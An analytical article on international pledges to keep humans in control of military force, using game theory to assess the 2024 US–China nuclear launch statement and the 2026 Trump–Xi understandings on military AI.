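# Mutual Pledges to Keep Humans in Control of Military Force

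## How a rival's promise could make human approval of force cheaper to keep

Mutual pledges on human control of military force are promises between governments that people will decide when their armed forces use weapons. Diplomats took up the subject as armies began to buy autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and decision-support systems, which gather information, rank targets or propose actions for a human who then decides. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the Chinese government's published summary of the meeting extended the idea to artificial intelligence in general, and the two sides agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither arrangement includes a means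 of enforcement or verification, according to a 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks, an American online defence magazine. Other groups of governments have made broader promises at summits on military AI and have discussed rules at the United Nations.

A state has a practical reason to want such a promise from its rival. Human approval takes time, and how much the delay harms the state depends largely on whether its rival is delayed too. In an invented case, a crew guards a harbour with interceptor missiles, and its rules require an officer to approve each shot. Twelve attack drones appear six kilometres out, flying at 50 metres a second, so the crew has 120 seconds. The officer needs 15 seconds to confirm that each track is a drone and not a light aircraft, and to approve the shot. She gets through eight, and four drones reach the harbour even if every interceptor hits. If a second officer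 had to spend another 15 seconds checking each track before the first moved on, eight drones would reach the harbour. The attacker's drones pick their own targets without human approval and arrive together.

If the only change were that one of the attacker's officers had to approve each attack, also taking 15 seconds each time, the drones would arrive one at a time and the harbour's single officer would keep up with all twelve. She follows the same rule in both cases, so the harbour's earlier disadvantage came from the attacker's lack of one.

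Competitive pressure is the incentive to drop a safeguard because a rival without it may act faster or win. A government that keeps its officer whatever the rival does practises unilateral restraint. In a reciprocal pledge, two or more states promise each other restraint, jointly or in parallel. Such a pledge is attractive because it might turn the first version of the harbour example into the second.

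A pledge to keep humans in control of force can require human control or, more strictly, several-person approval. Human control means that a person, not a machine, makes or can stop a decision to use force. A commander who has studied a target for an hour meets this requirement, but so does an operator who approves whatever the screen proposes every 15 seconds, or a supervisor who could have aborted the attack but did nothing else. The diplomats who draft these pledges rarely specify how much the person must know or do. Several-person approval requires the consent of more than one person, any of whom can refuse. It guards against one person's panicked or corrupt judgement, but it takes longer. Most of the pledges governments have made can be satisfied by one person's control.

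### The ladder of commitments

States can bind themselves to a rule more or less tightly. The loosest form is a unilateral declaration, in which one government announces a rule for its own forces. A political commitment is a public promise, often made jointly by several governments, that is not binding in international law. A treaty is legally binding, and the tightest form is a treaty with verification, which gives each party a way to check that the others keep their promises. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, describes unilateral declarations and political commitments as alternatives to formal treaties for American arms control, and notes that a state taking a unilateral initiative expects others to reciprocate. States can also adopt confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of exercises, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand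 each other's conduct without limiting anyone's forces.

More formal agreements may not make restraint firmer. The economist Thomas Schelling (2005) gives a reason in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960. The United States and the Soviet Union had by then stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time without detailed negotiations, a signed document or inspection rights. Schelling thought that the main sanction behind any arms control agreement, the expectation that each side will abstain only if the other does, was probably at work anyway. If he was right, a signature matters less than what each government believes about the other, and the question becomes when that belief is enough to restrain a state.

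### Two games

In a game theory model, two states each choose whether to keep human approval of force or automate it, without knowing the other's choice. If both keep it, each scores 3. If both automate, each scores 1, because neither has gained on the other and both are exposed to the machines' mistakes. A state that keeps approval while the other automates scores 0. The kind of game they are playing depends on the score for automating while the other keeps approval.

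| A state's own choice | Rival keeps approval | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 3 | 0 |
| Automate (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Automate (assurance game) | 2 | 1 |

If automating alone yields 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that expects its rival to keep approval gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by automating, so it automates. A state that expects its rival to automate gets 0 by keeping approval and 1 by automating, so it also automates. If the state thinks its rival will keep approval with probability *p*, the expected value of keeping approval is 3*p*, and that of automating is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Automating is therefore better by 1 for any *p*. A promise that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the expected value of automating from 2.2 to 2.8, but the state still automates because the advantage of 1 remains. The rival reasons the same way, so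 both get 1 when they could have had 3.

If automating alone pays only 2, the game is an assurance game, or stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Keeping approval is still worth 3*p*, but automating is now worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so keeping approval is better when *p* is greater than one half. At a belief of 0.4, keeping approval is worth 1.2 and automating 1.4, so the state automates. At 0.6, the values are 1.8 and 1.6, so it keeps its officers. A promise that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore reverses the state's choice without changing any weapons or payoffs, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the same promise did not change the choice. Schelling and Morton Halperin made a similar point in 1961. As a post on Arms Control Wonk (2019) recalls, they counted among the uses of arms control the assurance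 that the other side will match one side's restraint.

The threshold of one half depends on the scores chosen, and it changes considerably with how much a state is harmed by being cheated. Suppose a state that keeps approval alone scores −2 instead of 0, because the first missed attack would destroy its air force. Keeping approval then beats automating only when *p* exceeds three quarters. If the state is large and resilient enough to score 0.5 when it keeps approval alone, *p* need only exceed one third. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the fear of being exploited drives states apart more strongly than any other part of the calculation. He added that a state able to withstand being cheated need not guess what the other will do, because it can wait and respond afterwards.

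Of the two games, the harbour looks like a prisoner's dilemma. When many fast weapons arrive at once, a side without approving officers wins engagements that it would otherwise lose, and it gains most when the other side still has such officers. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, used the same term at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026. He saw governments caught between adopting responsible restrictions and not wanting to limit themselves against their adversaries, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). If his diagnosis holds for the whole field, the non-binding principles on offer at the summit could not, by themselves, change what a self-interested government does in a single round. *Arms Races and Negotiations*, by the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004), makes the same point about the start of wars. When each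 side sees a large advantage in striking first, the payoffs are likely to be those of a prisoner's dilemma, and talking beforehand does not help.

The decision to launch nuclear weapons looks more like an assurance game. A machine that could launch by itself might save some minutes, but its error could destroy the state that owns it, so automating alone is hardly better for a state than having both sides leave the decision to people. Schelling listed avoiding false alarm, panic and loss of control among the interests that Washington shared with Moscow, and he insisted that this common interest did not depend on trust. The analysis in War on the Rocks makes much the same point about Washington and Beijing, neither of which would want to stumble into a war that a machine had set off. But Schelling also complained that new weapons had "inhumanly compressed" the time for decision, and a government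 that fears losing its missiles before anybody can answer will see little value in being the only side to keep human approval. It is still in an assurance game, but a harder one, with a threshold nearer three-quarters than one-half.

Decision-support systems are hard to classify. A staff works faster when software ranks its targets, but the value of that speed against a rival that ranks them by hand is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies from one front to the next. Governments may also misjudge which game they are in. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which set out the options almost as a game theorist would: Britain builds and Russia does not, Russia builds and Britain does not, or both build. Its author concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the fourth possibility, that neither country would.

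### How doubt spreads

Two governments may fail to keep human approval even if both would rather keep it. One reason is the security dilemma, from which Jervis's essay takes its title. Measures that make one state safer make others less safe, whatever its intentions. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but that navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast, trade or colonies. A government that replaces the harbour's officer with an automatic system may likewise want only to protect the harbour, while its neighbour notices that similar software could direct an attack. Jervis thought the effect was worst among leaders who do not understand it, because they assume the other side knows their weapons are defensive and so read its alarm as proof of bad intent.

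A second mechanism does not require misunderstanding. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) studied how a small initial chance of attack can grow when each side fears what the other fears, even if both calculate rationally. Baliga and Sjöström applied the idea to arms races. As an invented example, suppose a government faces one of 100 possible rivals and does not know which. Ten of them would automate in any circumstances. Another 15 would automate if they saw a 10 per cent risk of facing an automated opponent, so they do too, which raises the risk to 25 per cent. That is enough to make 30 more automate, which raises it to 55 per cent. The last 45 are states in the assurance game above, which give up human approval once the risk passes one half, so they also automate. All 100 have now automated, though 90 of them would have been content to keep human approval if the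 rival did. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, if governments' private payoffs vary widely enough, an arms race becomes certain even when the states that would arm regardless are extremely rare.

A pledge can stop the chain near its beginning if it persuades the nervous 15 that they are probably not facing one of the 10 determined automators. It does not need to change what those 10 do.

### When words are cheap

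Economists use the term cheap talk for messages, such as promises, that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable but may still affect what the listener believes (Farrell and Rabin 1996, *Cheap Talk*). Baliga and Sjöström also apply the term to arms control treaties, because no world court enforces them.

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out, and self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when the promise is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to keep human approval fails both tests, because a state that has convinced its rival does best to automate, and it wants to be believed whether or not it is sincere. In the assurance game, the promise is self-committing, because a state that expects restraint in return prefers to show restraint. It is still not self-signalling, because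 a state that secretly means to automate scores 2 if its rival keeps human approval and only 1 if its rival automates, so it also wants to be believed.

The mathematician Robert Aumann concluded from this that promises are worthless in a stag hunt. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect, without proving it, that talk will still do a good deal to bring the hunters together. In their numerical example, a hunter should go after the stag only if the other is more than seven-eighths likely to do so, a much higher threshold than the one half used here.

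Baliga and Sjöström come closer to a proof with a model of three types of government. A very tough government always arms. A normal one arms only when almost sure that its opponent will. A fairly tough one wants above all to do whatever its opponent does. Before choosing, each can send a conciliatory or an aggressive message. In the equilibrium they construct, the normal and very tough governments both send the conciliatory message, because both chiefly want the opponent unarmed. The fairly tough one sends the aggressive message because it would rather face a hostile opponent than an unpredictable one. The messages therefore carry information even though very tough governments send the same one as the normal majority. If very tough governments are rare enough, this exchange of messages cuts the probability of an arms race from one to nearly zero.

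That condition is the weak point in applying the result to real pledges. The result shows that unenforced promises can matter between rivals who both mostly want restraint, but it offers no reassurance to a state with good reason to think its rival would automate regardless. Baliga and Sjöström also warn that cheap talk is no remedy when the danger comes from a faulty warning system rather than doubt about the rival's wishes. A pledge of human control is a slightly unusual case because it promises the safeguard that would catch a false alarm. A government that believes the pledge has less to fear from the other side's sensors, even though the pledge does not improve them.

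Laboratory evidence also suggests that promises help somewhat. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports an experiment in which people played three simple games with no information about their opponents, with non-binding messages (cheap talk), or with knowledge of what their opponent had done in the previous round. Messages and observation each produced more cooperation than no information, but neither worked perfectly, and which worked better depended on the game. Students playing for small sums are a poor stand-in for general staffs, but the comparison is still relevant because a rival's promises and its past conduct are competing evidence of what it will do.

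Breaking a public pledge may also hurt a state more than the theory assumes. Jervis notes that a state which exploits others can lose prestige, and that they may be quicker to arm against it later. Suppose that breaking a public promise while the rival keeps it lowers a state's payoff by 2 points. The payoff for automating alone then falls from 4 to 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. Only the historical record could show whether any government has ever suffered such a loss over human control.

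### When the game repeats

States usually face each other more than once, and repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each state keeps human approval as long as its rival has, and automates for good after the first breach. A state that automates first gains 1 point in that round (4 instead of 3), then loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Let *w* be the weight that it gives to each round relative to the one before. The later losses add up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*), which at least equals the gain of 1 when *w* is one third or more.

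The weight reflects both patience and the chance of another round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called it the shadow of the future. The calculation assumes that the rival sees a breach at once. If a violator goes undetected for several rounds, it collects 4 in each, and sustaining restraint then requires a larger weight.

One third is also a bare minimum because it assumes each state is certain that the other is following the rule. Suppose instead that the rival may either follow the rule or automate from the start. With a weight of one half, a state's total over all rounds is 6 if both follow the rule, 5 if it automates from the start against a rival that follows the rule, 2 if both automate from the start, and 1 if it follows the rule against a rival that automates from the start. These totals rank the outcomes exactly as the assurance game does and give the same threshold, so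 a state does better to follow the rule if the rival is more than one half likely to do so. With a weight of 0.9, the threshold drops to one in eighteen. Jervis made the general point that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be analysed much like a stag hunt. A promise can therefore matter in the harbour after all, provided that the two sides expect to keep meeting.

This reassurance has limits. A war that one side expects to win in its first hour is close to a single round, and so is a nuclear exchange. Jervis also stresses that leaders cannot bind their successors, so the other player may change between rounds. He recommended inspection, which gives warning of trouble, and splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that at each step each side risks little and sees whether the other has cooperated.

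### Four questions for every pledge

The four questions drawn from the games apply to real diplomatic promises, whether two presidents or eighty governments made them.

A pledge can raise a rival's confidence only about the conduct it covers. A promise about nuclear launch gives a government no assurance about the drones over its harbour, and a state could keep a promise to involve one person somewhere by having an officer approve whatever the software proposes.

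A state that keeps the pledge gives up what it would gain by automating alone and risks what it would lose by holding back alone. In military terms, the size of that gain and loss is the difference between the two games. A pledge that requires almost no sacrifice is easy to keep and may be worth having as assurance, but compliance with it is weak evidence that it restrained anyone.

The repeated game depends on whether a rival could see a breach. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer inside a command post really made a decision.

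In a prisoner's dilemma, a state may sign a pledge and go on automating. In an assurance game, a state that already trusts its rival keeps human approval without any pledge, so continued restraint after signing does not prove that the pledge helped. Stronger evidence would be that a government changed course after its rival's promise, cited the promise as its reason for turning down a faster system, or dropped its own rule when the rival broke its word.

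## The 2024 US–China statement on nuclear launch decisions

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping held their last meeting of Biden's presidency in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. In its summary of the meeting, the White House (2024) reported that the two men had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2024), said in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* that the two countries had not made such a statement before.

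The pledge consists of matching words in summaries that the two governments published separately, and neither president signed anything. Its scope therefore depends on a single sentence. Nuclear launch was a good subject for a first promise because it resembles an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same.

### From Geneva to Lima

Biden and Xi had agreed a year earlier at Woodside, near San Francisco, that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department in the American delegation. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist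 Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side sent officials from its defence ministry.

The two accounts of the day suggest a quarrel. Watson wrote that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, China protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules. Neither account mentioned nuclear weapons. Sullivan later conceded in the Indian newspaper Mint that the talks had produced no significant results, though he thought they had identified risks that needed more work.

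Earlier that month, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control of nuclear weapons. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he said, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), an RSIS commentary on the Geneva talks by the Singaporean analyst Manoj Harjani, proposed human control of nuclear weapons as the next topic. Harjani pointed to the growth of China's arsenal from an estimated 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 at the start of 2024.

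China held out for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed, Sullivan replied only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and that there was one now. In Mint, he wrote that the negotiation had taken more than a year because Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Dealing separately with Washington, he wrote, would reveal a difference between China and Russia.

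Sullivan had a personal interest in presenting the result as hard-won, but Russia's conduct fits his account. In a December 2024 submission to the United Nations, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed writing "meaningful human control" and similar terms into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, includes the submission in its fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

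### Three versions of one paragraph

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two English accounts of the Lima meeting. The main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has a page time of 08:28 on 17 November. A longer commentary by a spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), has a page time of 12:04 the same day. The commentary is closer to the American text than to the main readout.

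| Subject | White House | Chinese main readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decision | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | "stressed the need to maintain human control" | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" |
| AI risks | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Nothing | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

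After the verb, the wording of the nuclear clause is identical in all three texts, as one would expect if diplomats had agreed on it in advance. The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" may matter, since affirming a principle means committing to it, while stressing it only calls attention to it. But the difference may also be a translator's choice, and the second Chinese text removed it within hours.

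The omission of the sentence on military AI is harder to dismiss, because that sentence was the only part of the paragraph that covered non-nuclear weapons. China published it in a spokesperson's commentary but left it out of the main record of what Xi had said and agreed. The nuclear clause therefore has a more authoritative source for anyone trying to hold Beijing to its word.

The clause is broader than news reports of it suggest. It does not mention artificial intelligence and, read literally, applies to any machine, including a simple electrical relay. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report by National Public Radio's White House correspondent, summarized it as saying that humans and not artificial intelligence should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The reference to artificial intelligence comes from the surrounding paragraph and from Sullivan,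 who described it as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine.

In the phrase "the need to maintain human control", the verb "maintain" implies that people already had control, so neither government had to change anything. "The need to" is also weaker than "we will", which the United States, Britain and France had used in a joint paper in 2022. Neither government defined "human control". The Arms Control Association distinguishes a person "in the loop", who must authorise a weapon's attack beforehand, from a person "on the loop", who can intervene but whose input the weapon does not need. If a system would launch five minutes after detecting an attack unless the president cancelled, a government could argue that it had kept its word because a person could stop the launch.

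The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that governments still had no shared understanding of any of these terms. Tianjiao Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, has urged Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

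### The steps of a nuclear decision

The clause refers to "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but a launch involves several decisions. In simplified form, satellites and radars first warn of a possible attack. Officers then assess whether it is real, where it came from and what it will hit. Staff present the leader with options, usually from plans drawn up in peacetime. The leader gives an order, and crews check that it is genuine and release the weapons. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, so a leader who wants to respond before it lands has less than that for all five steps.

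Only the fourth step clearly falls under the Lima clause. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out US nuclear policy, the Biden administration went much further. It promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. That wording covers the three steps leading up to the order as well as the one that carries it out.

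| Step | What happens | Lima clause, 2024 | US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sensors report a possible attack | No human required | Human in the loop for critical actions |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether it is real | No human required | Human in the loop for critical actions |
| Options | Staff present possible responses | No human required | Human in the loop for critical actions |
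| Order | The leader decides | Human control | The president decides |
| Release | Crews verify the order and launch | No human required | Human in the loop for critical actions |

Even the wider promise has a gap, because the government that made it decides which actions are critical. But the two texts differ greatly, and informed readers have missed the difference. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, cited the Lima agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never supplant human judgement "in the authorization or execution" of a launch. Biden and Xi had agreed only to keep the decision under human control. A state that replaced its missile crews with software but left the launch order to its president would still have kept the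 Lima pledge.

The narrower wording may have made agreement possible. As the reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan, China had refused about two months earlier to endorse the text from a summit on military AI in Seoul. That text used the long formula, which covers human control over informing as well as executing nuclear decisions. The sentence China then accepted covers only the decision. China may have had other reasons for agreeing, such as a preference for dealing with Washington directly, and Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing.

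### Machines in the other four steps

Governments most want AI in the steps that the Lima clause omits. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France conducted in the months before Lima, reported that all five saw value in AI for detecting threats early, building a picture of events and supporting decisions. All five also accepted the idea of keeping humans in the loop, but the study could not determine how far they meant the same thing by it.

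Three weeks before the Lima meeting, the head of US Strategic Command, which commands the country's nuclear forces, said that advanced AI would give "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence. His successor told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were now "integral" to the command's mission because they help it to analyse vast amounts of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes both men. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, worries about how such software would shape the launch decision, which remains with the president. A leader with minutes to act might receive a menu of responses devised by an algorithm, and people under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement (automation bias).

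A machine can determine much of the result even when a person gives the order. In a hypothetical set of 100 alarms, real attacks cause ten and faults cause 90. A human analyst checks each alarm with a separate radar, confirming all ten real attacks and wrongly confirming nine of the false ones. An attack reported to the leader as confirmed then has a 10 in 19 chance of being real. If the analyst is replaced by a program that relies on the same satellite data as the first alarm and repeats its mistakes, the program confirms all 100, and the chance falls to one in ten. In both cases the leader receives the same message and still decides alone, and the Lima clause treats the two systems alike.

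Software could also improve these steps. If the new program used independent sensors and caught false alarms that the analyst missed, the leader would be better informed than before. The benefit depends on whether the check is independent and whether someone has time to question it. The 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France described procedures that would give leaders sufficient time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis, as SIPRI has noted. Neither the United States nor China included anything comparable in its Lima readout.

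How far China has gone in bringing AI into its nuclear systems is difficult to establish. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), by SIPRI researcher Lora Saalman, surveys the evidence. The Straits Times reported that she regarded the Lima statement as an important point of convergence, even though both countries showed signs of bringing AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. According to a summary of her paper in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026), the United States has historically published a great deal about its nuclear command, while China has published little. American analysts therefore have little evidence of Chinese intentions, while Chinese analysts can read congressional testimony. Washington has more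 to gain than Beijing from an honest promise by the other side, but is less able to tell whether that promise is honest.

### One person is enough

The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, without anyone's consent. Russia said in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that its president makes the decision, as *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a nuclear policy newsletter from Strategic Simplicity, noted. Human control of the decision requires only that one person give the order, so a president who launches in a rage or because of a misread radar report keeps the pledge as fully as one who first consults the cabinet for an hour.

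The Lima clause does not require several people to approve a launch, or protect a second official's power to refuse one where that power exists. It also omits the steps carried out by people who might balk in practice, such as a duty officer who disbelieves the warning or a crew that hesitates over the order. A government could automate those jobs, making the leader's order more certain to take effect, without breaking its promise.

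American policy protects the people who carry out launch orders somewhat better, though only as a by-product. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This keeps people involved in releasing the weapons but gives them no right to judge whether the order is wise. Kimball made a similar point when he warned against adding computer errors to the danger of irrational behaviour by the few leaders with sole authority to order a launch.

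### What the promise cost

The Lima pledge required no military concessions from the United States. Washington had already made a wider promise with Britain and France in August 2022, and repeated it in its nuclear posture review that October. It had no automated launch system to give up, and the pledge did not restrict its use of AI outside launch decisions.

China had not made this promise publicly before. But nobody has pointed to a Chinese system that Beijing cancelled or slowed because of the statement. Sullivan said in Lima that he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. If China had no plan to automate the launch order, it too gave up nothing by making the statement.

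China made a diplomatic sacrifice if Sullivan is right that a separate deal exposed a difference with Russia. That does not prove China was sincere, because a sacrifice persuades a rival only if a dishonest government would find it harder to make. Moscow would have been just as irritated whether or not Beijing meant to keep its word.

In the assurance game, what the promise might have achieved depends on how confident each state already was in its rival. With the threshold at 75 per cent, a promise that raised a state's confidence from 70 to 80 per cent would change its choice, but one that raised it from 95 to 97 per cent would not. Sullivan's remark about imminent risk suggests that Washington's confidence was already near the upper end. No comparable Chinese statement shows how confident Beijing was in Washington.

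### Systems outside the pledge

The Lima statement is a political commitment by two of the nine nuclear-armed states. In June 2025, SIPRI (2025) counted just over half of the nine as having explicitly promised to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. By July 2026, the Arms Control Association listed statements of some kind from seven, all except Israel and North Korea. These statements vary a good deal. Britain promises "human political control", India states that nuclear decisions will remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle and urges others to endorse it.

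In the same 2026 report, Russia promised decisive human involvement in the field of nuclear weapons. Strategic Simplicity describes this as the first such statement from Moscow. Russia also has Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s designed to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command, described it after the Cold War as only partly automatic. Senior officials would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then registered nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the General Staff, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system still existed, but outsiders cannot confirm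 how it works today.

According to Yarynich, Perimeter keeps a human in the launch sequence, though not the president. The duty officers would be deciding under extreme pressure, with almost no information beyond what the system provided, but they could still decline to fire.

A law that North Korea's parliament adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces and provides that, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. The law does not explain whether a computer or an officer with standing orders would carry out that plan. An officer seems more likely, because North Korea has limited warning sensors. The ambiguity may be deliberate, since the threat works best if an attacker believes that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

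Both cases point to a gap in the Lima clause, which does not specify when the human must decide. If Kim chooses the targets and the trigger in peacetime and a machine later acts on them, he can claim that a human made the decision. Washington or Beijing could make the same claim.

### A first step, or an empty one

Sullivan defended the statement without relying on any danger being close. "You need to start somewhere," he told reporters, and he thought a simple proposition about human control was a good place. He saw a larger risk that two countries with nuclear weapons and advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. The analysis in War on the Rocks likewise cites the Lima agreement as "modest progress" in getting nuclear-armed states to accept human control.

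Critics reply that the two presidents renounced something neither had planned. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House (2026) write that governments find it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, but have still made no formal commitment to renounce it. In their view, the military consequences of AI come from how organisations absorb it into training, doctrine and routine. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that fear of machines launching weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats.

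The criticism is right about 2024. Nothing on the public record suggests that either government was about to automate the launch order, and the clause did not cover the steps that both were automating. The criticism is less convincing about the future. If missiles become faster and warning times shorter, a government that now sees no reason to delegate the decision may find one. It would then have to explain away its own leader's public promise, which its rival could quote. It is unclear whether that would deter a frightened government.

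Sullivan was plainly right that the two rivals could agree on a sentence about AI and nuclear weapons, which had been in doubt before Lima. His claim that they would build on it needed time to test. He admitted on the day of the agreement that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance of carrying it forward. In May 2026 that administration did restate the American policy, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. China's government wrote in a November 2025 white paper that weapons systems must remain under human control and that humans must bear ultimate responsibility.

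These texts show that the principle survived a change of president, but not that the Lima statement preserved it, because Washington's wording comes from its own 2022 policy and Russia adopted a similar line without a bilateral pledge. The United States also became no more willing to accept the principle in other forums. In 2025 it joined Russia in opposing a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

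The obvious next step would have been for American and Chinese officials to define what human control required at each stage of a launch. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to implement or enforce the principle. The Lima clause did not provide for inspections, notifications or follow-up meetings, much like the two countries' 1998 promise not to target each other. When the two governments returned to human control in 2026, the United States had a different president and the subject was much broader.

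## The 2026 Trump–Xi understandings on human control of military AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the last meeting, Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. That would go far beyond the nuclear clause of 2024, but almost the only evidence for the agreement is what Bessent said in a television interview.

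### Beijing and Washington

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had not formally discussed the risks of AI since 2024, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). China gave no details of what the talks would cover. Bessent said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which has little to do with how the two armed forces use AI.

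Some Chinese scholars wanted the talks to go further. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending the Lima principle to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed rules to it. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control was unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on red lines instead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University described a security dilemma in which the harder each country seeks safety through a technological lead, the less safe both may become. She favoured exchanges on equal terms but warned that China would not accept rules that Washington alone had defined.

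Before Xi visited Washington in September, Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of national security incidents involving AI. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. China then wrote in its readout that "AI must be kept under human control".

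The White House published its own list of results late the following night. It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about SI incidents. Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel, but said only that it "respects the US side's wording" on the name. The ministry also announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

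Both governments have therefore publicly endorsed the dialogue and the channel. The sentence on human control comes from the Chinese readout, whereas in Lima both governments published the same words about nuclear weapons. The September sentence is also general enough to cover hospital software as well as missile batteries. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement, and the announcements that followed hardly changed that.

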